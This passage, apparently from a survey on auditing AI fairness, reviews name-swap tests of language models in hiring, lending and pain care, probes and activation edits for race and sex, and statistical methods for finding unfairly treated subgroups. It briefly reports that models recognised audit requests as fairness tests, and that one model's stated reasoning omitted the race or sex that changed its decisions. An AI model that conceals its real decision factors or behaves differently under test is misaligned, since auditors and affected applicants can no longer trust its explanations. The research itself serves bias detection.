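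In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted that experiment for 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of short profiles that were identical except for a distinctively black or white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected white names 2.12 percentage points more often than black names, compared with the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues give for human recruiters at the same employer. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Several favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B, while GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed between generations, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

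As with FlipTest, the gap does not show how many individual answers differ. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs (15%). About 2,180 of these favoured the black name and about 1,460 favoured the white name.

Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, because a language model can change its answer when given exactly the same text again. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of six models in which 2.5% to 23.7% of clinical decisions changed on repetition. An earlier audit of emergency triage found that changing a patient's sex altered 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, but an auditor can't tell how much of that was bias without rerunning the unchanged cases.

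Young and Matthews measured this instability in their own audit of 17 models in 24 configurations. They used pain cases, including 50 written by clinicians, and signalled race and sex with either a label or a name. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Ratings of pain severity differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, since an initial study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, the same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

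Newer models have also done well in hiring and lending tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to two models with public weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three proprietary ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). The models judged job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the name. None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Shortlisting rates for job applicants with black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point. The study used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, so the result may not hold for very different applicants.

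When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of one application under different names, the models always ranked them equally, and in 89% of cases they described the request as a test of fairness or bias without being prompted. They also ranked the copies equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence about race. The researchers therefore mixed applications of different quality. The models then described the request as a test unprompted in only 2% of cases, and their rankings still showed no significant racial gap. Being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any the researchers measured for race.

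A name is one of several ways to signal group membership. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Names and past conversations produced little average difference between black and white users, but dialect and explicit labels often did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made the answers more favourable to black users and others made them less so. A model that passes a name test may therefore still treat users differently because of their dialect.

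Adding more signals makes a CV more realistic but makes the result harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of 2,484 CVs, with different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions of character. Five mostly older models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But the male versions also used words such as "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". A follow-up with 300 CVs separated these effects. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Some models can thus give women lower salary estimates, even though other tests find that models select women for interview more often.

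The instructions also affect the measured bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran a simple test on about 110 real CVs, and models told not to discriminate showed almost no bias. They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these three models for their reasoning before the decision removed their gaps, but the gaps returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Any bias by sex favoured women.

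Meta's description contained language about diversity that might have explained the result, but deleting it made little difference. Removing names doesn't solve the problem either, because the models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from a historically black college over those from a mostly white one, although a college can indicate more than race.

These tests still lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only one occupational field. Even so, they are a reason for caution about the reassuring results from newer models, which Vohra and Ravikiran obtained with minimal instructions and no company details. Reading a model's stated reasons wouldn't have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, and its stated reasoning never mentioned either.

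## Looking for group membership inside the model

A model's stated reasoning can leave out the influence of race or sex, but an auditor with access to its activations can look for group membership there. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a person's group from the activations.

### What a probe establishes

To probe a loan model for applicants' sex, an auditor runs applications from men and women through the network without changing its weights and records the activations at one layer, often the last one before the output. The auditor then applies the classifier two-sample test, training a logistic regression to predict sex from these activations instead of from the features. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about sex, but not that the network uses it or that using it harms anyone.

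Suppose a network's last layer has two activations. $h_1$ measures an applicant's finances, and $h_2$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. One lender's score is $h_1$ and another's is $h_1+h_2/2$. A probe that predicts sex from the activations has an AUC of 1 for both lenders, although only the second score depends on sex. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) argues more generally that probes find correlations and don't show whether a property is involved in the predictions.

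To show that a model uses information about group membership, the auditor has to change that information and see whether the decisions change. Showing that this use causes harm requires evidence about outcomes, such as refusals or missed diagnoses that would not have occurred otherwise. Using group membership can also be beneficial, as with Wisconsin's separate risk tools for men and women.

### Removing the information

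*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing a property from the activations and checking whether the predictions change. The simplest version uses the probe's weights $w$ as a direction and subtracts the part of each person's activations that lies along it:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

In the example, $w$ points along $h_2$, so the subtraction sets $h_2$ to zero for everyone. Scores stay the same at the lender that uses only finances, but every man's score at the other lender falls by half a point. The subtraction therefore distinguishes two models that give identical probe results.

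Removing anything from a network may damage it, so the test needs controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two. Removing the same amount of random information should do less damage than removing the property, and putting the property back should restore performance.

If removing a property from a model's activations doesn't change its output, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the property. Removing a straight-line direction can miss information that lies in a combination of activations, like the combination of renting and car ownership that identified a person's group in the earlier example. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed the correct answer from a language model's activations, and the model's performance did not drop.

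Removing the direction for sex can also exaggerate how much the model uses sex. If men in the data have longer careers, that direction may carry some information about experience, and deleting it would change decisions even at a lender that bases them only on experience.

### Networks trained for equal approval rates

The clearest evidence that a network can infer group membership and use it comes from *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022), which studied image classifiers trained to be fair by the standard of demographic parity. Developers often claim that such networks can't treat men and women differently because their only input is a photograph.

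One way to train such a network is to add a penalty to its loss:

$$\lambda\,\big(\bar p_{\text{men}}-\bar p_{\text{women}}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar p$ is a group's average predicted probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network could reduce the penalty by discarding everything related to sex. But earlier work had proved that the most accurate way to limit a gap in positivity rates is to use a different cutoff for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which.

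The researchers used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "attractive". They took nine attributes and tested every combination of one as the target and another as the protected attribute. For each of the 72 pairs, they trained networks with 12 penalty strengths and probed the last layer. Stronger penalties were associated with more accurate probes in 71 pairs, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. For networks that predicted "attractive", the probe's accuracy for sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

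To find out whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs. One, $f(x)$, predicts the target without regard to fairness. The other, $g(x)$, is close to 1 for men and 0 for women. A weighted sum gives the decision score:

$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2.$$

The network gives the favourable label when $F(x)$ is above zero, so it explicitly applies different cutoffs to men ($f(x)>-a_1-a_2$) and women ($f(x)>-a_2$). The researchers then chose $a_1$ and $a_2$ to imitate the penalised network. For "attractive", the imitation agreed with the penalised network about as often as a second penalised network, trained from a different random start, did.

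They could now change a person's apparent sex by replacing $g(x)$ with the typical value for the other sex. This changed up to 30% of "attractive" decisions for the fairest penalised networks, and up to 35% with massaging, a method that alters borderline training labels to even out the groups. Retraining with a new random start changed only about 7%. When apparent sex was changed, one group only gained favourable labels and the other only lost them.

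An audit of positivity rates would have shown an improvement. In the penalised networks, the gap stopped shrinking at about 10 points, but massaging could cut the original gap for "attractive" by at least 80%. The two-output network, which treats the sexes differently by design, came even closer to parity.

The result doesn't hold for every network. In one that predicted smiling, the penalty narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, and so few decisions changed that the researchers couldn't tell whether unequal treatment was occurring. The appendix to *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* reports probes for race on a second set of photographs, FairFace, where stronger penalties again tended to make race easier to predict, but it doesn't report how many decisions would change with apparent race.

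The percentages also describe the imitation, not the penalised network, so they can't identify people the network treated unfairly. And they show unequal treatment only if people with the same $f(x)$ are alike in the relevant respects. Lohaus and colleagues concede that biased training labels would undermine this assumption. For example, if an employer's past ratings understated women's work, a lower cutoff for women might correct the error. The researchers still argue that such networks would often be unlawful under US rules against disparate treatment, the American term for direct discrimination.

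### Race and sex in medical images

In medicine, the concern is that a network might use a patient's race or sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found age, race and sex encoded in the activations of networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye scans and skin photographs. The paper says that this encoding "leads to fairness gaps", but Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, considered it unclear how to establish that a network uses the information.

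Newer results don't support a simple link between how strongly a model encodes group membership and how much its performance differs between groups. In the chest X-ray model that *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined, probes predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. The performance gaps ran in the opposite order, at 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race.

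In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built several classifiers on one pretrained network, Rad-DINO, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. Probes for race had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 on features from early layers and about 0.95 on features from late layers. Gaps between groups were largest for the classifiers that used early layers or a mixture of layers. The mixture encoded race almost as strongly as the late layers did, so the strength of the encoding did not predict the size of the gap.

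Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, directly tested whether classifiers use patient characteristics, using 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images. They removed one characteristic at a time from the activations of six pretrained networks, retrained a simple classifier on what was left, and measured how much worse it became at detecting ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

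| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race, black or white | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers barely needed race or sex for accuracy. This doesn't show that the classifiers ignored them, partly because a retrained classifier can find substitutes. A more flexible probe could also still predict sex (0.97) and race (0.91) after the removal.

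Overall AUC is also insensitive to this kind of bias. Suppose sick patients score 1.2 standard deviations higher than healthy ones on average, and a model subtracts 0.25 standard deviations from every black patient's score. If one patient in five is black, the overall AUC changes by only about 0.001. But with the threshold midway between the sick and healthy averages, the model detects 73% of sick white patients and 64% of sick black patients.

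Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found differences of this kind. They tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert, a collection from another hospital. Within each hospital, AUC didn't differ significantly between racial groups for any classifier. False positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly for 107 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, typically by 12 percentage points, and for 54 on CheXpert, typically by 6. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained networks on racially balanced data, and even when they used a network with random weights.

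Kim and colleagues report an average AUC gap of 0.069 between racial groups, which hardly changed when they removed race. The gap is the highest AUC among four groups minus the lowest, and noise makes that difference positive even when a model works equally well for everyone. The four groups' average AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767, so much of the gap may be noise that no edit could remove.

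The false positive gaps are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that the classifiers use race. Kim and colleagues found that the share of positive findings differed between racial groups by up to 20 percentage points. When these shares differ, applying one threshold to accurate scores produces unequal error rates even if the classifier doesn't use race (see the discussion of infra-marginality).

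*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* offers a better way to test whether encoding a characteristic contributes to a fairness gap. The method is to train many versions of a classifier that encode the characteristic more or less strongly, then check whether the fairness metrics change with the strength of the encoding. This requires the ability to retrain the model.

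### Editing language models

Language models that screen applicants can be edited while they run, with no retraining. Karvonen and Marks did this for the hiring gaps that appeared when they added company details to their instructions. They averaged a model's activations over texts about black and white people, and took the difference as a direction for race. They found one for sex in the same way. At every layer, they then moved each activation $v$ to the midpoint between the groups:

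$$v'=v-(u\cdot v-b)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint along it. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points fell below 2.5 in every test and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also shrank the gap between members of alumni groups from historically black and mostly white colleges. Because the directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, the smaller gap is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' other qualities.

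Nguyen and Tan (2025) had more mixed results in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They looked for the part of Gemma 2B's activations that could be copied from one applicant to another with the same effect as swapping the names. The best match reproduced the decision in 85% of admissions cases, but it took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. They then either averaged this part across applicants or removed it. The table shows the percentage of applicants admitted.

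| Edit | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Average the race part | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| Remove the race part | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| Remove a random part of equal size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging reduced the researchers' measure of bias by 57%, but it reversed the gap between black and white applicants. In a hiring task, averaging reduced bias by 38%. Removing either the part representing race or a random part made the model reject everyone. A model that rejects everyone satisfies demographic parity, so an auditor should check the overall acceptance rate after any edit.

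The edit also failed when the applications changed from prose to bulleted lists, where averaging the race part cut admissions from 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks's single direction transferred much better between tasks, perhaps because it disturbs far less of the model.

Internal measurements can also help trace where a bias arose. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared language models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. After this training, the models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the training shifted the final layer's contribution to hiring in favour of women and black candidates and slightly against disabled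 ones.

A model's activations can differ between groups even when its approval rates are nearly equal. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically black names. But the average difference in activations between the two versions grew through most of the network. When the researchers added 40 times this difference to the middle layers, the model rejected nearly all the 32 applicants with white names it had previously approved.

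This shows that the information can affect decisions, but not that it normally does. The average difference is about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 is a drastic change. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, but they were also much smaller, which makes them a weak control. Applying the same change in the opposite direction is a better control. It had little effect on approved applicants with black names, so the direction mattered as well as the size. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5 14B, and the method produced no reliable changes in Llama 3.1 8B.

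In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) identified a direction for a person's expertise. Pushing Gemma 2 2B's activations along it raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. They report that a user's stated race or sex shifted the activations along this direction even when the complexity of the model's answers hardly changed. However, they state in one caption that differences by race and sex were not significant. The evidence that this direction affects hiring is therefore much stronger than the evidence that race or sex shifts activations along it.

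## Finding bias in small and overlapping groups

Most of the audits so far, whether they examine decisions or activations, compare men with women or one race with another. A classifier can look fair in both comparisons and still turn away nearly every black woman. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves half of them:

| Approved | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
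| White | 245 of 450 (54%) | 205 of 450 (46%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| All | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

This lender satisfies demographic parity by sex and by race, even though it approves only 10% of black women. Black men's high approval rate offsets this in the comparison by race. In the comparison by sex, white women's approval rate needs to be only slightly above average to offset it, because there are nine times as many white women as black women.

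In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can also arise unintentionally, and they found similar patterns after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites 2019 experiments in which common techniques for making classifiers fairer often achieved parity between broad groups but not between combinations of those groups.

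### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues' definition covers a whole collection of subgroups. A classifier meets it, for a tolerance $\gamma$, if every subgroup $g$ in the collection satisfies

$$P(g)\cdot\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid g)-P(\hat Y=1)\big|\le\gamma.$$

The first factor is the subgroup's share of the population, and the second is the distance between the subgroup's positivity rate and the population's. A version for false positive rates counts only people whose true label is 0.

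Multiplying by the share lets the auditor ignore groups too small to measure, but it also gives little weight to serious harm to small groups. In the table, the product is 0.02 for both black women (0.05 × 0.40) and white women (0.45 × 0.044). So a 40-point shortfall for black women counts no more than a 4-point advantage for white women, and an auditor who set $\gamma$ at 0.02 would pass the lender. If a group made up 1% of applicants, the lender could refuse all of them and score only 0.005.

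The collection of groups needs limits, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that an auditor can describe with protected attributes. That still leaves many groups, because a description can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no attribute. With 10 attributes there are 59,049 possible descriptions, and with 20 there are about 3.5 billion.

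Finding unfair subgroups is limited more by computation than by data, since the sample size needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair subgroup is essentially as hard as finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes better than a constant guess. If black women have an unusual approval rate, knowing who is a black woman helps predict who gets a loan. Conversely, a rule that helps predict the decisions picks out a group with an unusual rate. Learning theorists had already shown that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can find such a rule in every case, though ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search groups defined by 18 protected attributes in data on crime in American communities.

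### Why tiny groups have extreme rates

Take a subgroup of 20 people whose true approval rate is 50%. The standard error of the observed rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{20}}\approx0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. The observed rate will fall between 30% and 70% about 96% of the time, which is a very wide range for an audit.

An audit of the two Asian women in the COMPAS file can report only a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. In a group of two, the observed rate is 0% or 100% at least half the time. Small group size is the most likely explanation for many of the 0% and 100% rates in published audits. The usual standard error formula uses the observed rate in place of the true one, so it gives zero at 0% or 100% and makes the least reliable figures look exact. If a lender refuses all five members of a group, the group's true approval rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%. Generating artificial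 members, as in intersectional canonical sets, doesn't solve this problem.

Testing many groups creates a second problem, which is that some groups can look disadvantaged by chance. If a lender's true approval rate is 50% in each of 50 separate groups of 20 people, there is a 65% chance that at least one group will have an observed rate of 25% or lower. An auditor who picks the worst group and tests it as though it were the only one will often report discrimination that doesn't exist.

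### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, correct for this with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It needs no access to the model beyond its predictions for people outside the training data. To bound the disparities of many groups with 90% confidence, the auditor would:

1. Calculate each group's disparity, for example its false positive rate minus the overall rate.
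2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Recalculate every disparity.
3. Multiply each group's change by a weight that keeps tiny groups from dominating, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat this 500 times, and find the value that 90% of the recorded results don't exceed.
5. Divide that value by each group's weight to get its margin of error.

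The cutoff allows for the largest error in any group, so all the bounds hold at the same time. In the simplest version, the weight is the square of the group's share of the population, so the margin for a group with 5% of the population is 100 times as wide as for a group with 50%. A rescaled version reduces that ratio to about three.

The guarantee applies to large samples. In simulations with 100 people, bounds that should all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 82% to 84% of trials. With 1,600 people, they did so in 88% to 91% of trials.

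Applied to COMPAS, the method partly supports Northpointe's side of the dispute. Among defendants marked as high risk, black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants, with 90% confidence. Cherian and Candès then computed bounds for 58 combinations of race, sex and age. The bounds supported equal precision for several groups of black defendants, but not for all. The labels tended to be more reliable for young men than for white defendants overall.

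Requiring every bound to hold at once is strict, so the researchers offer a looser procedure for flagging groups. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group and sorts them from smallest to largest. With 50 groups and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, the threshold is 0.2% for the smallest p-value, 0.4% for the second, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then flags that group and every group earlier in the order.

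Cherian and Candès used this method on 6,781 COMPAS defendants to look for groups with false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average. It flagged younger black defendants and nearly every group under 25. When they looked for groups with precision more than 5 points below average, it flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. This agrees with Corbett-Davies and Goel's finding that COMPAS overstated women's risk. In a separate test with census data and 89 groups, at most 4.5% of flags were wrong on average, below the 10% limit.

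The flagging procedure still needs a minimum group size. If all five members of a group received a high-risk label, every resample that includes any of them also gives a rate of 100%, so the estimated uncertainty is close to zero and the procedure will probably flag the group. The bounds are safer here because they rely mainly on the variation in the whole population. They give a tiny group a margin that is too wide to be useful rather than misleadingly narrow.

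### Scanning for the worst-treated subgroup

An auditor who doesn't want to list the groups in advance can search for them. Conditional Bias Scan, which Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) describe in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, looks for the part of a protected group that fares worst relative to similar people outside it. An audit of COMPAS false positives among black defendants works like this:

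1. Keep only the defendants who did not reoffend.
2. For each black defendant, estimate the chance that a defendant of another race with the same sex, age, charge and prior arrests would get a high-risk label. The estimate gives more weight to people whose features are common among black defendants.
3. Start with a random subgroup and score how far its actual labels exceed these estimates. Change one feature at a time, such as the age ranges included, to whichever set of values raises the score most. Stop when no change helps, then restart from another random subgroup.
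4. Run the same search on shuffled data, where any bias is due to chance, and check whether the real score is higher than the best scores found there.

A feature with 10 values has 1,023 possible sets of values, but the scoring formula lets the search find the best one by checking only 10. Step 4 accounts for multiple testing by comparing the best result of one search with the best results of others.

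The researchers inserted biases into 100 altered versions of the COMPAS data. Their scans identified the affected subgroups more accurately than two other methods, one based on the work of Kearns and colleagues. The advantage was much smaller in the easy case, where the bias covered the whole protected group.

On the real COMPAS scores, the scan for racial bias picked out black men, whose false positive rate was 44%, compared with 19% for other men. Among defendants of both sexes, the rate was 42% for black defendants and 20% for others, so focusing on men widened the already well-known gap by only three points. For age, Boxer and colleagues found that men aged 25 or over with at most five prior arrests reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores and records. The scores had looked well calibrated when they compared all older defendants with all younger ones.

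### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

A scan that improves one feature at a time can miss the worst subgroup. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, use a solver that can prove it has found the subgroup with the largest difference. Their measure compares two populations $\mu$ and $\nu$, such as approved and refused applicants:

$$\mathrm{MSD}=\max_g\,\big|\mu(g)-\nu(g)\big|,$$

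where $\mu(g)$ and $\nu(g)$ are the subgroup's shares of each. The auditor converts the protected attributes to yes-or-no form and gives the two populations equal total weight. The solver then decides which attributes to include in the description, subject to a minimum group size (10 people in the experiments), and continues until it has ruled out every better description or run out of time.

In the lender's case, black women are 1% of approved applicants and 9% of refused ones, a difference of 8 points. The other three combinations also differ by 8 points. This is no coincidence. If $r$ is the overall approval rate and $r_g$ the subgroup's rate, Bayes' rule gives

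$$\mu(g)-\nu(g)=\frac{P(g)\,(r_g-r)}{r(1-r)}.$$

Apart from the constant $r(1-r)$, this is the quantity in the definition of subgroup fairness. When applied to decisions, the measure from Němeček and colleagues therefore ranks subgroups in the same order and underweights small ones in the same way. They present it as conceptually different because they designed it to compare datasets.

The measure's main advantage is that the required sample grows in proportion to the number of attributes, while for distances such as Wasserstein it can grow exponentially. A tight guarantee still requires a large sample. With 10 yes-or-no attributes and 1,000 people in each population, the published formula allows the true value to exceed the estimate by up to 44 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 5 points requires about 78,000 people in each population.

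Results on real data were much better than this worst case. The researchers made ten comparisons with census records, five between people with different true labels (such as incomes above and below $50,000) and five between pairs of states. The number of possible subgroups ranged from about 1,200 to more than 5 billion. The solver found the best subgroup within 10 minutes in 237 of 250 runs. The estimates stabilized with far fewer records than Wasserstein distances needed. Maximum mean discrepancy did about as well, but it doesn't identify a subgroup. The study shows that the search works, but it didn't test whether the search finds bias in a model, because none of the comparisons involved a classifier's decisions. The software package *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes the search and a simpler test of whether one named subgroup exceeds a chosen tolerance.

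### Choosing whom to query

Auditing a small group with random queries takes many queries, because few of the people queried belong to the group. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose queries that each contain one person from each group. The model's owner reveals only how the decisions compare. With two groups, the answer is 1 if only the first person is approved, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both get the same decision.

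The auditor starts with a set of candidate rules for how the classifier answers queries. If all the remaining candidates predict the same answer to a query, the auditor skips it. Otherwise, the auditor submits the query and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong answer. The auditor can then use any surviving candidate to estimate the largest gap in positivity rates between groups. Simple random sampling needs four times as many queries to halve the error of this estimate. For a given set of candidates, this active selection needs at most about twice as many, and for some sets the number of queries eventually stops growing as the target error shrinks.

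On COMPAS, the estimate was off by 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for an earlier active method. Both errors are trivial next to the chance variation in who is included in the dataset, which would be about 1.3 percentage points for two groups of 3,000. Errors this small also depend on a good list of candidate models. Rebuilding the whole model sometimes brought the error to almost zero because the true model was on the list.

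A version of the method for dishonest owners queries the model about several similar people and takes the most common answer. When the owner could falsify up to 40% of answers, its error on COMPAS rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error from rebuilding the model rose from 0 to 0.074. But the error of 0.019 without cheating is nearly 900 times the error in the first comparison, so the headline figure is a poor guide to how accurate an audit would be under other conditions. The method also measures only demographic parity, and no choice of queries can make up for a pool that contains just two Asian women.

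### When the model will change

According to *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), statisticians have developed fairness audit guarantees mainly for fixed models. Companies often update their models. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers a company that tells the auditor which kinds of model it might adopt next. The auditor estimates the current model's parity gap from its decisions, then looks for possible replacements with the same gap.

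The number of decisions needed depends on what the researchers call the statistical parity (SP) dimension, which reflects how many different patterns of group disparity the possible replacements can produce. It is never larger than the standard measure of how hard the models are to learn. For example, a straight-line classifier can approve or refuse three people in eight ways, but if two of them are women and one is a man, these produce only five different gaps in approval rate between the sexes.

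The required sample size grows at least in proportion to this dimension, and halving the error quadruples it. Unequal groups require a larger sample. If one group makes up 5% of the sample, the auditor needs about five times as many decisions to guarantee a given accuracy as with equal groups. If the possible replacements are flexible enough to fit any pattern in any amount of data, no sample is large enough.

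In the experiments, a neural network or a random forest replaced a logistic regression. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on a dataset of student grades. The paper's text states that the errors stayed below a tolerance of 0.5 points, but its results table contradicts this.

Keeping the same gap after a model update is also a weak guarantee. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in every combination of race and sex, then switches to the model in the table at the start of this section. The gaps by sex and by race are zero before and after the update, but the approval rate for black women falls from 50% to 10%.

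### The limits these methods inherit

All these methods work from decisions or scores, and many need true labels, so they share the limits of output metrics, including infra-marginality. In one simulation, Boxer and colleagues raised a subgroup's base rate while keeping the predictions well calibrated, and the scans based on error rates still reported the subgroup. A difference in base rates may also explain the flags for COMPAS defendants under 25, since 56% of younger defendants reoffended, compared with 46% of older ones. A finer search also reproduces any bias in the arrest records.

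The methods also cannot establish why a subgroup fares badly. Conditional Bias Scan comes closest, because it compares people whose other features are similar. But its results, like those of situation testing, depend on which features the auditor includes.

Searching for combinations also requires data on several protected attributes for each person, and many companies don't record even one. An auditor without this data can cluster people by their other features and look for clusters with unusual error rates, but has to work out who is in each cluster.

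## Audits of systems in use and what the law asks of them

### Clustering Dutch students

Clustering people without knowing their group has been tested on at least one real government system. Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home lived at their stated address. DUO used a simple points rule to help choose whom to investigate. The rule was based only on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, and gave more points to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents.

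Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, obtained the data that DUO had processed. They had no record of any individual's origins, but the national statistics office supplied totals for each combination of the three features. Their method works like this:

1. Set aside 20% of the students for testing.
2. Put everyone else in one cluster, and note whom the rule marked as high risk.
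3. Find the cluster in which that label varies most, and split it in two by grouping students with similar features. Repeat until the clusters reach a minimum size.
4. Assign the test students to the nearest cluster, and check whether each cluster's high-risk rate differs from everyone else's, with a correction for multiple tests.

For 214,599 students in 2014, this produced three clusters.

| Typical students in the cluster | Share of students | Marked high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
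|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

If the high-risk label was unrelated to background within each cluster, these figures imply that the rule marked about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others as high risk.

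The clustering contributed less to this than it might seem. It used the same three features as the rule, so it was almost bound to find a cluster with a high rate, whether or not the rule disadvantaged any ethnic group. With so many students, the difference was also bound to be statistically significant. The link between the cluster and migration background came from the official statistics. Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for human experts and say it cannot establish unlawful discrimination on its own.

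The auditors used demographic parity because DUO had established the true outcome for only 3,179 students. DUO itself had requested the official statistics after concerns about bias. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

### When cost stands in for illness

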